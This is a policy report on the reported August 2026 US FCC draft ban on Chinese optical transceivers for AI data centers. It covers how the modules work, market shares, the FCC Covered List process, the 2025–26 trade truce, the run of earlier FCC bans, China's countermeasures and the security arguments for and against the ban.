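# China's response to the August 2026 US draft ban on Chinese data-center devices

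## What optical transceivers do, who makes them and how the US can bar them

On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that carry data over fiber inside AI data centers. Chinese companies make more than half of the world's supply and sell much of it to American cloud companies, so a ban would hurt both Chinese exporters and the US data-center buildout. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed its interests, according to the Reuters report, which Aaj News ran as *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026).

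### Inside the module

An optical transceiver is a metal-cased module, about as long as a finger, that turns electrical signals into light for a fiber-optic cable and turns incoming light back into electrical signals. Chinese sources call it an optical module. It plugs into a socket on a server's network card or on a network switch (the machine that passes data from one cable to another), and a technician can swap it without opening the server or switch.

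Data centers need these modules because copper cables can't carry fast signals far enough. An electrical signal fades along a copper wire and leaks into neighboring wires, and both problems worsen at higher data rates. The newest equipment is approaching 200 gigabits per second on each lane, and at that rate plain copper cable becomes impractical beyond a meter or two, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. The chips in an AI cluster are spread across many racks and have to exchange results many times a second.

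When a chip in one rack sends data to a chip in another, the data first goes to a network card, which feeds it into the transceiver as electrical pulses on several parallel lanes. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second, typically over eight lanes of 100 gigabits each. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the pulses, which blur as they cross the circuit board, and restores their timing. A laser supplies light, and a modulator varies its brightness in step with the pulses. On each lane, the modulator sets the light to one of four brightness levels about 53 billion times a second. Each setting encodes two bits, so a lane carries slightly more than 100 gigabits per second, which leaves a little room for error correction. The light travels through a fiber to a second transceiver, in the switch. There a photodetector converts the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens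 the current, and another DSP recovers the bits.

The switch works electrically. It reads the address on each packet of data, picks an outgoing port and passes the packet to another transceiver, which turns it back into light. Ding and Kataria (2026) point out in *Opus*, a design for optical networks in AI data centers, that every switch on the route adds delay and uses power because the signal must be converted from light to electricity and back. In a network with two tiers of switches, a message between distant racks goes up through one switch, across a second and down through a third, crossing four fibers and eight transceivers.

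Fast modules mostly use two kinds of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) puts the laser and the modulator on one chip. A continuous-wave (CW) laser emits steady light, and a separate modulator, often on a silicon chip, encodes the data onto it. Both are in heavy demand. *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, reported that Nvidia, Google and Meta were reserving laser makers' capacity, and that those makers were doubling their combined monthly capacity to about 50.7 million units.

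A transceiver also contains a small microcontroller, which handles none of the traffic. It sets the laser's current, monitors the temperature and reports the module's condition to the switch or server over a slow control line. Because it runs firmware, it is an obvious place to look for the malware that US officials reportedly fear. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm that follows optical equipment, sees no genuine security risk here. It argues that a transceiver stores nothing and has no outside management connection of its own, that the non-Chinese machine around it manages it, and that cloud companies often encrypt the link anyway. This is a good answer to concerns about stolen data but a weaker one to concerns about sabotage, which also matter because the draft ban reportedly aims to prevent disruption of service. Encryption does not stop firmware from shutting a laser down. Neither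 Reuters nor Cignal AI cites a case of a tampered transceiver.

### How many a cluster needs

Engineers usually connect AI chips in tiers. Each chip plugs into a leaf switch, and each leaf switch connects to several spine switches, so any chip can reach any other. If every leaf switch has as much capacity up to the spine switches as down to the chips, all the chips can send at full speed at once, and the network is called non-blocking. With 64-port switches, a non-blocking network for 1,024 chips with one network port each needs 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches. Each leaf switch has 32 links to chips and 32 links to spine switches.

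That makes 1,024 links from chips to leaves and 1,024 from leaves to spines, or 2,048 in all. If all the links are optical, each needs a transceiver at both ends, so the cluster needs 4,096 transceivers, or four per chip.

Real designs closely match this arithmetic. For a cluster of 1,016 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists 32 leaf switches, 16 spine switches and 2,044 cables. But NVIDIA uses twin-port modules that each serve two links, so the number of physical modules is only half what the arithmetic suggests, and two published counts for the same network can differ by a factor of two. In NVIDIA's *Major Components*, the parts list for a cluster of the same size, the compute network uses 1,536 twin-port modules in the switches and 508 in the servers, plus four single-port modules for management machines, or about two modules per GPU. The separate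 storage network adds another 627.

Bigger clusters need more transceivers per chip. A two-tier network of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 chips, so larger clusters need a third tier of core switches. For a three-tier "fat tree" of switches with k ports each, *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives k³/4 end points and k³/2 links between switches. The links from the chips to their first switch add another k³/4, for a total of 3k³/4, or three links and six transceivers per chip. With k = 64, that is 65,536 chips and 393,216 transceivers. NVIDIA also sells designs with a core tier, which it adds when a customer joins several of its 576-GPU systems, according to its *Network Fabrics* page.

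A cluster needs fewer transceivers if its leaf switches are close enough to the chips to connect by copper cable, because only the links above those switches then need to be optical. The 1,024-chip cluster would then need 2,048 transceivers, or two per chip, and a three-tier network would need four per chip. Google's Ironwood chips follow this general pattern, with copper for short connections and optics between racks, according to TrendForce.

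Ding and Kataria propose replacing the electrical switches with optical ones, which need no transceivers because they steer light without converting it to electrical signals. In their tests and simulations, this cut the cost of the network by a factor of up to 4.27 and lengthened each training step by less than 6.7% at realistic switching speeds. Chip companies are also moving the optics into the same package as the switch chip, an approach called co-packaged optics. The draft ban concerns the plug-in module, which is still the standard part.

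### Who makes them

Cignal AI (2026) reported in April that worldwide revenue from "datacom" optical components, the kind used inside data centers, passed $19 billion in 2025, up more than 70% from 2024. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.7 billion. Two Chinese companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, lead in fast modules. According to *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a think-tank commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, they supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers.

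Coverage of the draft ban gave several figures for the Chinese share, which are easy to confuse. Reuters, citing the market research firm Counterpoint Research, gave Innolight 27% of the data-center market. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) is also a source for two larger figures, which cover all Chinese makers together. The 56% figure comes from TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026). Martindale (2026) called it "global market share" in the headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, but TrendForce was estimating factory capacity. The figure for the fastest modules comes from LightCounting, another research firm, and reached English readers through The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026).

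| Figure | What it measures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Innolight's share of revenue from data-center transceivers | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| 34% | Innolight's share of revenue from datacom optical components | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| Nearly two thirds | Chinese makers' share of transceivers supplied worldwide, in units | No year given; published August 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
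| About 60% | Chinese makers' share of datacom transceiver revenue | No year given; published August 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60% | Chinese-headquartered suppliers' share of datacom optical component revenue | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| 56% | Chinese makers' share of contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules | Estimate for 2026 | TrendForce |
| Over 60% | Innolight and Eoptolink's joint share of modules at 800G and above | No year given; published August 2026 | LightCounting, via The Next Web |

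Much of the gap between Cignal AI's 34% for Innolight's market share and the 27% reported by Reuters is probably due to the different periods they cover, though Cignal AI presents its figure as a correction. Cignal AI put the share at 25% a year earlier, and it rose to 34% while the whole market doubled, so its data would suggest a figure not far from 27% for the whole of 2025. The two firms also define the market slightly differently, with one counting transceivers and the other optical components.

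The table groups companies by nationality, not by where their factories are. Innolight and Eoptolink have built large automated production lines in Thailand, and Counterpoint Research says that final assembly and testing for US customers often happen in Southeast Asia. Innolight also uses a separate brand, TeraHop, for its non-Chinese business. A rule against Chinese companies would therefore stop quite different shipments than a rule against factories in China.

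Counterpoint Research estimates that two US companies, Coherent and Lumentum, had about 17% and 6% of 2025 transceiver revenue. It doubts that either could absorb the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. A third American maker, Applied Optoelectronics, took in $81 million from datacom components in the first quarter of 2026, compared with Innolight's $2.6 billion. The gap is partly due to the markets US vendors chose. In May, TrendForce (2026) reported that they have tended to concentrate on higher-value optics, such as those for long-distance links, while standardized high-volume modules have gone mostly to Chinese suppliers.

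Chinese transceiver makers also depend on the United States. Innolight earned 61.7% of its first-quarter revenue there, according to The Next Web, citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The Chinese makers buy their signal processors and many of their lasers from American and Japanese companies.

### How the FCC can keep a device out

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, has authority over parts inside a data center because it regulates radio interference. Most electronic devices give off some radio-frequency energy, even if they aren't designed to transmit. Unless an exemption applies, they need an FCC equipment authorization before a company may import or sell them in the United States. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) note in *Tip of the Spear*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that this requirement covers products with digital circuitry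 or power supplies as well as wireless devices. A transceiver sends its data as light, which lies far above the radio spectrum, but the circuits that drive its laser give off radio-frequency energy because they switch billions of times a second.

The FCC requires certification for some devices and lets suppliers of others declare that their products conform. It has proposed ending these supplier declarations for every product category on its Covered List, including for American-made products. Goel and colleagues write only that data-center hardware with radio-emitting parts "could theoretically" go on the list. By August 2026 the FCC had listed whole categories of foreign-made drones, consumer routers, power inverters and robots, but no category of data-center parts.

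The Covered List is the FCC's list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. Congress ordered the FCC to keep it. The process of adding equipment starts when a national security authority, such as the Department of War, or a group of agencies convened by the White House issues a national security determination. This is a finding that the equipment poses such a risk, with a definition of what the finding covers. The FCC does not reassess whether the threat is real.

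The FCC then publishes a notice adding the equipment to the list, usually on the next business day. For consumer routers, it received the determination on Friday 20 March 2026 and listed them on Monday 23 March, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). A bureau within the FCC has issued these notices under delegated authority. The agency has argued in court that anyone who objects must first ask the full Commission for review, which can delay a court's review of the substance.

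From then on, listed equipment can get no new authorization, and nobody may lawfully import or sell it without one. The list therefore works as an import ban, although it doesn't formally contain one. It applies to new models and new variants of old ones. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a guide by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, says companies face more risk from refresh cycles than from current inventory. Transceivers have short cycles. Cignal AI expects many revisions of the 1.6T generation and another round of cost-cutting redesigns at 800G, and thinks all of these would count as new.

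Models that already have an authorization may stay on the market, at least at first. In October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for ending further imports and sales of such models, though customers may keep using the ones they own. It applied that procedure on 26 June 2026. *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes the June order as covering everything that firms on the list produce. But the title of the FCC notice, which Goel and colleagues cite, refers only to equipment that joined the list in 2024 or earlier. A newly listed transceiver would fall outside that order, but the FCC could later use the same procedure to end sales of models it had already authorized.

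Early entries on the list named particular companies, such as Huawei. Recent entries name a type of product and cover it from any foreign country. Under these entries, a device is "foreign-produced" unless it meets the federal government's test for a domestic product. To pass, it must generally be made in the United States, with domestic components worth more than 65% of the total cost, rising to 75% in 2029. An entry that applied this test to transceivers would cover modules that American companies assemble abroad as well as Innolight's.

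A producer can keep selling a kind of product that is on the Covered List if it gets an exemption called conditional approval. It applies to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security and submits details of its ownership down to 5% stakes, a detailed bill of materials, the origin of its software and firmware, and a dated plan, with money committed, for manufacturing in the United States. Approvals can expire. Morrison Foerster found that most of the companies approved so far have their headquarters or legal home in the United States or an allied country. A rule that mentions no country can therefore still work mainly against China. Reuters' sources described the same plan for transceivers, and in September the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) also expected any ban to go through the Covered List, though the FCC had announced nothing.

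Entries on the FCC's list can be narrowed after publication. The FCC listed foreign-produced power inverters in July 2026. Within weeks the Department of War issued a second determination, and a notice from the FCC (2026) recorded that inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit should come off the list. An entry can also affect products that contain the listed part. TrendForce asks whether a finished network switch containing Chinese transceivers would still get an authorization, and the FCC has already used its rulemaking power against listed equipment that manufacturers build into other devices.

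### Who speaks for China

China's embassy in Washington answers questions from the American press, and its comment was the first Chinese reaction to the Reuters report. The Foreign Ministry in Beijing states the government's diplomatic position, mostly through spokespeople at regular press briefings. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's export controls and announces most of its trade countermeasures. Unlike an embassy comment, a MOFCOM notice can change what a company may legally ship.

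## October 2025 to July 2026: a trade truce and a run of FCC bans

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and their governments agreed to suspend many of the trade measures they had imposed on each other that year. The Commerce Department then held back several planned restrictions on Chinese technology, but by the end of July 2026 the FCC had banned new foreign models of drones, consumer routers, mobile robots and power inverters.

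### What the two sides agreed

In the Busan truce, the United States agreed to take 10 percentage points off the tariffs it had imposed over Chinese fentanyl exports and to keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It also agreed to suspend its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year. China agreed to suspend its retaliatory tariffs, buy at least 25 million metric tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 and end its investigations of American chip companies. It also agreed to suspend the export controls on rare earths and related goods that it had announced on 9 October.

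Only one of the American commitments dealt directly with technology. Washington suspended a rule known as the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that runs US export controls, had announced the rule in September. It extended the export restrictions on companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist, to any company in which they own at least 50%.

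The affiliates rule governs what foreign companies may buy from the United States. Neither the White House's account of the deal nor MOFCOM's mentions the FCC or restrictions on what Americans may buy from Chinese technology companies. MOFCOM did refer vaguely to American commitments on investment and to "individual cases" involving companies, so the two sides may have had unpublished understandings.

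On 28 October, two days before the presidents met, the FCC adopted its procedure for stopping imports of models it had previously authorized. The FCC said the old rules allowed Huawei, Hikvision and other listed companies to keep selling older devices that it now considered dangerous.

### The Commerce Department holds back

In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved several restrictions on Chinese technology ahead of a presidential summit then planned for April (*US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, as published in The Standard). One would have restricted sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers. According to the story, the others were bans on China Telecom's US operations, US sales of TP-Link routers, and the US internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile, along with a measure against Chinese electric trucks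 and buses.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that after the truce, leaders told staff in the Commerce office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The department didn't comment on that instruction, but said it was still using its powers against such threats. It had removed the head of the office in January. But the truce can't be the whole explanation, because two sources also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge, had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025. Kessler reportedly wanted support from the White House and the commerce secretary first.

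Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, told Reuters that the pause gave Beijing new leverage over American data centers and AI just as Washington was trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths. Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US trade representative, was not surprised by the pause. She said the Chinese had made it very clear that they took stabilization to mean no more export controls or other restrictive technology measures. They could enforce that view by threatening new curbs on rare earths, which Cutler said "ties the president's hands".

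If Cutler is right, Beijing would have seen a new import ban as a breach of the truce whether or not the published terms covered it. MOFCOM has argued since at least May 2026 that the FCC's restrictions breach the truce. The published terms give that argument little support, although a run of new bans doesn't fit a general promise of stability.

### Drones and routers

The Commerce office had been working on rules for drones, small routers and data-center networking equipment. By the end of March 2026, the FCC had restricted both drones and routers through its Covered List. In *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis described this as an apparent shift from using Commerce's powers to using the FCC's. The firm noted that Commerce had also been preparing the data-center rule and that more categories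 could follow.

The FCC listed drones on 22 December 2025, a day after it received the national security determination. Commerce had published an advance notice about a possible drone rule almost a year earlier. The new entry covered all foreign-produced drones and their critical components, including flight controllers, navigation systems, batteries and motors. It also covered communications and video surveillance equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel. Congress had told the FCC to list that equipment under certain conditions.

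The agencies behind the determination warned of attacks, spying and data theft, especially around the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. They also wanted an American drone industry that could supply the country in wartime. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) records their statement that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States". The aim of building up a domestic industry supported Beijing's later charge that the FCC's bans were protectionist.

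Within weeks, on 7 January 2026, the Department of War cleared drones and components that either were on its "Blue UAS" list, having passed its security tests, or met the federal test for a domestic product. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), both exemptions end on 1 January 2027 unless a newer determination replaces them. The department planned to reassess by then whether imports of foreign models on the Blue UAS list were holding back the domestic industry. The exemptions do not cover the DJI and Autel equipment that Congress had singled out.

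The router ban of 23 March 2026 covered consumer-grade routers made in any foreign country. In its fact sheet, the FCC (2026) cited three hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, in which attackers used foreign-made routers against American infrastructure. As usual with the Covered List, the ban applied only to new models. It didn't cover the larger routers that companies install, so it didn't apply to data centers.

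Foreign producers could apply for conditional approvals lasting up to 18 months. By late June the FCC was still granting exemptions as new requests came in, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026).

A month before the router ban, Reuters had listed a ban on TP-Link's routers among the measures on hold. The FCC's entry didn't name TP-Link, but FDD judged that it mainly affected that company. TP-Link says it is an independent American company and denies being under foreign control.

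The administration that had paused the Commerce rules was also responsible for these bans. The White House convened the group of agencies whose determinations on drones and routers the FCC had to follow. The Supreme Court also widened the president's power over regulators, which made it even harder to see the FCC as independent of the White House.

The administration's reason for restraining Commerce while using the FCC is less clear. One plausible reason is that the new Covered List entries named no country, so officials could present them as general security rules even where they mainly hurt Chinese companies, whereas the Commerce measures that Reuters described were openly aimed at China. Adding to the Covered List was also quicker, and Congress had already forced part of the decision on drones.

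### Laboratories, telecom operators and cables

On 30 April the FCC turned to the laboratories that test devices before it authorizes them. It had already barred 23 labs that the Chinese government owned or controlled, but most Chinese labs were still testing American electronics, according to *FCC to vote on proposal to ban Chinese labs* (Shepardson, 2026). The FCC said about 75% of electronics were tested in China.

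The rules the FCC adopted that day were fairly mild. Some devices get a faster review if they were tested by a lab in the United States or in a country that has a testing agreement with it. Labs must also disclose where their staff work. The FCC only proposed the stronger measure, according to Hogan Lovells' *FCC targets equipment testing and telecom licenses*. It would stop recognizing labs in countries without such an agreement, including China. Products tested in those labs would leave the market over the two years after the FCC adopted final rules.

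The FCC also proposed new limits on telecom operators. Companies on the Covered List, which include China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, would lose their automatic permission to carry phone and data traffic between US states and would have to apply individually. The FCC also asked whether to bar American carriers from connecting their networks with those companies. Devdiscourse's *FCC Moves to Restrict Chinese Electronics Testing* described a further proposal to stop three Chinese telecom companies from operating data centers in the United States. These proposals partly overlapped with the telecom bans that the administration had reportedly shelved before February.

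MOFCOM responded the next day that the FCC's repeated restrictions undermined the "hard-won stability" of trade relations and went against the consensus between the two presidents. MOFCOM said it would "resolutely take necessary measures" if the United States persisted, according to an AFP report that RTHK ran as *Sino-US ties set for new test as labs ban looms* (2026). It announced no countermeasure at the time.

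The submarine-cable rules of 25 June were final. They require a license for companies that own or operate the terminal equipment connecting an undersea cable to networks on land. A blanket license covers most of these companies, but not those under Chinese control or on the Covered List. License conditions also forbid cable operators to use principal equipment made by companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. These details come from Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*.

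The same rules simplified the application process for other cable companies. Applicants that meet ten security standards will usually skip a review by Team Telecom, the group of agencies that examines foreign involvement in American telecoms. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) presented faster cable construction as a main purpose of the rules and linked it to the computing demands of AI.

A day later, on 26 June, the FCC used its October procedure to stop imports and sales of authorized equipment that was added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier. The ban affects Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, as well as devices containing software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It took effect on 16 July, according to *Import Ban Expanded by FCC* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

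Equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua is on the list only for certain uses, such as public safety and the protection of government buildings, so the bar doesn't stop dealers from importing authorized models for other customers. The FCC also suspended the bar on importing and selling this equipment for the physical surveillance of critical infrastructure. A federal appeals court had thrown out the agency's definition of "critical infrastructure" in 2024, and the agency hasn't yet adopted a new one.

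More than 20 small dealers and installers objected, some with hundreds of thousands of dollars of Hikvision inventory. One said all of its revenue came from Hikvision products. The FCC decided that security outweighed these losses and quoted a wireless industry group's comment that buyers had been able to find alternatives (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026). That argument would be much harder to make for optical transceivers, because Chinese companies supply most of the fast ones.

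### The Pentagon list and China's June countermeasures

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. On 2 June the White House announced a US–China Board of Trade to manage trade between the two countries, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. The board later produced a list of goods on which each side might lower tariffs.

On 8 June the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list of "Chinese military companies" (the 1260H list). Innolight, the largest maker of data-center transceivers, was among them, along with Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Wire China reported that the Pentagon had published a shorter version in February and withdrawn it without explanation. The final list came out after the summit, and officials may have been waiting for the meeting to pass.

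The listing mostly affects military purchases. The Pentagon cannot contract directly with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it cannot buy goods or services that they produce or develop, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Listed companies can still do business in the United States, so American cloud companies could keep buying Innolight's modules.

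MOFCOM responded to this measure on 22 June by adding ten American entities to its export control list, which bars them from receiving dual-use items (goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses). They included the drone maker Teal Drones and two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Caixin's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to 10 U.S. Entities* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) also lists Ball Aerospace and Oshkosh Defense.

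The ban applies to suppliers in any country if the items originate in China, and exporters had to stop current shipments immediately, as China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* explained. The same day, China's Finance Ministry told government buyers not to purchase products made by 46 American companies.

The procurement ban closely resembled the Pentagon's own restrictions. The export controls went further because they could cut a company off from Chinese materials it needed for civilian as well as military products. They also brought back a kind of measure that the truce had eased. The White House had said in 2025 that China would suspend or remove the trade blacklistings it had imposed on American companies since March of that year.

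Three days later, MOFCOM (2026) said that China had "no choice" but to take both steps in response to the Pentagon list. It didn't mention the FCC, though the router ban was then three months old and the drone ban six months old.

### Robots, inverters and a sharper warning

On 28 July the FCC added two more categories of foreign-produced equipment to the Covered List: mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged "robot dogs", and power inverters with a network connection. Solar farms, data centers and homes use inverters to turn direct current into alternating current. Officials feared that a foreign company could switch off inverters remotely or that an attacker could take control of a robot.

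The bans took effect immediately, but again only for new models. Producers could apply for conditional approval, and the bans didn't affect purchases by federal agencies, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026). The law firm Pillsbury noted that the FCC had separately proposed to stop imports of some foreign "military-grade" drones that it had already approved.

The bans covered a wide range of products but did little immediate damage to Chinese sales. China makes an estimated 85% of the world's humanoid robots, as Chan (2026) reported in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, but manufacturers shipped only about 15,000 worldwide in 2025. A Morningstar analyst told Chan that losing the American market wouldn't slow China's industry much. Another analyst expected limited pressure from the inverter ban.

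The Foreign Ministry said on 29 July that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its companies. The embassy in Washington used almost the same words about transceivers six days later. MOFCOM went further on 30 July, demanding that Washington revoke the bans immediately and saying that they discriminated against Chinese companies "under the guise of 'non-discrimination'". It added that China had shown restraint and would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States persisted (Zhang, 2026, *China opposes US over import ban*).

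MOFCOM's claim of restraint is broadly fair with regard to the FCC. It threatened to act in May if the FCC adopted the lab proposal, and again in July over bans already in force, but it carried out neither threat before August. Its countermeasures of 5 August responded to the whole series of FCC restrictions. In its explanation, published by Xinhua as *商务部新闻发言人就对美国联邦通信委员会、美国土安全部系列涉华消极措施实施反制答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM mentioned telecom operations, testing labs, drones, routers and submarine cables as well as robots and inverters.

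China had answered the Pentagon list within about two weeks. One possible reason for the difference is that the Pentagon named Chinese companies and said they had military ties, while most of the FCC's new entries named only a type of product. Beijing also had a reason to avoid a wider fight, because Xi was due to visit the United States in September.

On 31 July, the US Department of Homeland Security added 43 Chinese companies to its list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a 2021 law against imports made with forced labor in China's Xinjiang region. From 3 August, customs officers would presume that US law barred these companies' goods unless importers proved otherwise, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List*.

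This was the largest single addition since the law passed and the first since Trump returned to office. It expanded the list from 144 entities to 187. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Bars Imports From 43 More Companies Over China's Alleged Forced Labor* that the additions included Hunan Aihua, one of China's largest makers of capacitors, a basic electronic component. US officials believed the company bought chemical foil and other materials from Xinjiang. Beijing denies any abuses there.

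The two countries' lead trade negotiators had spoken by video on 30 July, the day before. MOFCOM later complained that Washington had gone ahead after that call despite repeated Chinese objections, according to Xinhua.

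## 4 August 2026: the reported draft ban on Chinese optical transceivers

Reuters reported the draft ban on Tuesday 4 August, a week after the FCC listed robots and inverters. Four unnamed people told Reuters that the FCC was working on a measure to stop imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials hoped to publish it in 2026, and it would take effect on publication. The sources stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve the measure, according to Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), an early printing of the Reuters story.

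### What was known about the draft

The FCC had published no text and announced no plan, so outsiders knew of the draft ban only from anonymous descriptions. The same day, POLITICO's *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) cited three industry officials familiar with the deliberations, who said the administration was "weighing" a ban and might use the Covered List. This makes it likely that the discussions were real, but the sources came from industry, and weighing a ban suggests an earlier stage than drafting one.

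Reuters also reported that the FCC might first bar new transceiver models from every foreign country and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, much as it had done with routers.

Some later coverage claimed more than Reuters had reported. On 11 August Martindale wrote in a headline that the FCC "proposes" a ban, but an FCC proposal is a public document that invites comments, and the FCC had not published one. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* described a ban on all Chinese-made transceivers, but Reuters had reported one on new models only. The Next Web said the FCC had narrowed a broader draft ban on Chinese data-center devices. It probably misread the Reuters headline, which used "devices" to mean the transceivers.

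The draft ban would cover only new models, so cloud companies could keep buying existing ones, though perhaps not forever. Three days later, Akin's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026) reported that the FCC had opened two proceedings to restrict devices it had already authorized, including some it had added to the Covered List the previous December.

Analysts disagreed about whether a ban would happen. Cignal AI was "not yet convinced" and left its market forecast unchanged. It pointed out that the administration had exempted transceivers from its 2025 tariffs and had then shelved the Commerce Department's restriction on Chinese data-center equipment. Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, told Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, that he thought a ban quite likely because the FCC had already used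 the same method against drones, routers, robots and inverters. Six weeks later, Chinese transceivers had still avoided the FCC's curbs, according to Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*.

### Could a transceiver spy or sabotage?

According to Reuters, the draft ban was meant to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in American data centers. A transceiver is poorly placed to steal data or install malware, but it could more easily disrupt service.

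All the traffic on a link passes through the module's signal processor, so in principle a compromised module could read it. But an 800G module carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction and can store only a tiny fraction of that. To get data out, it would have to insert extra packets into the stream, and the switches and firewalls beyond it would have to let them through to an outside address. The leading Chinese makers also buy their signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, according to Counterpoint Research. A Chinese maker that wanted to read the traffic would therefore have to tamper with an American chip or its firmware, or add hardware that a customer might find.

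Encryption makes theft harder still. Cignal AI says large cloud companies often require MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links. The switch or network card encrypts each packet before it reaches the transceiver, and the machine at the other end decrypts it and checks that it hasn't been altered. A compromised transceiver could therefore reveal how much traffic was flowing and when, but not what it contained. However, some operators don't turn MACsec on, and many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a rival to Ethernet that MACsec doesn't cover.

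Malware would have to travel over the module's slow control line, on which the microcontroller mostly responds to requests. To infect the switch, the malware would need to send a response that exploited a bug in the switch's software. That is possible but much harder than attacking a router, which runs a full operating system and is often reachable from the internet.

Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, takes the threat more seriously. She told Schuman that modern transceivers often contain firmware, memory and management interfaces, and warned of compromised firmware updates and falsified diagnostics. Updates normally go through the machine that holds the module, so the data center's operator decides when to install them but still has to trust the manufacturer about what is in them.

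Sabotage needs none of these steps. Firmware could count the hours a module has run and switch off its laser on a chosen date, or corrupt enough bits to force the machines to keep resending data. Encryption would detect the corruption but not prevent it. A large training run often has to wait for its slowest links, so a few thousand simultaneous failures could stop a cluster until technicians replaced the modules, quite possibly with spares from the same maker. The attack would probably work only once, and it would end the manufacturer's American business, so it makes more sense as preparation for a war or a severe crisis than as routine pressure.

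Schuman called the concern valid but so far hypothetical, and none of the consultants quoted in the article pointed to a real case of a compromised transceiver. Mahapatra described a transceiver as "a comparatively dumb device" and advised security chiefs to spend their money on guarding against compromised software suppliers and stolen logins instead. The lack of known cases is some evidence against routine spying, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that an attacker might be saving for later.

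Some experts suggested narrower remedies. Flavio Villanustre, a security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that testing and quality controls would be more reasonable than a blanket ban. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, proposed baseline security standards for data centers with sensitive AI projects, including checks on incoming hardware. Testers would have to examine every firmware update as well as the original module, and they could still miss a well-hidden timer, but testing wouldn't reduce supply.

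### The Huawei comparison and the fear of dependence

Reuters reported that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with Huawei. Small American telecom operators had installed Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks before Washington decided it was dangerous. Congress then provided about $1.9 billion to help them remove and replace it, according to *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念*, a 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site Guancha.

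Cignal AI calls the comparison spurious because Huawei's equipment had external management connections, which transceivers lack, and because only about $150 million of Huawei equipment was ever in use in the United States. The second point arguably helps the hawks. Even allowing for ZTE's share of the money, removing this fairly small amount of equipment cost several times its value, which is a reason to act before more Chinese equipment is installed.

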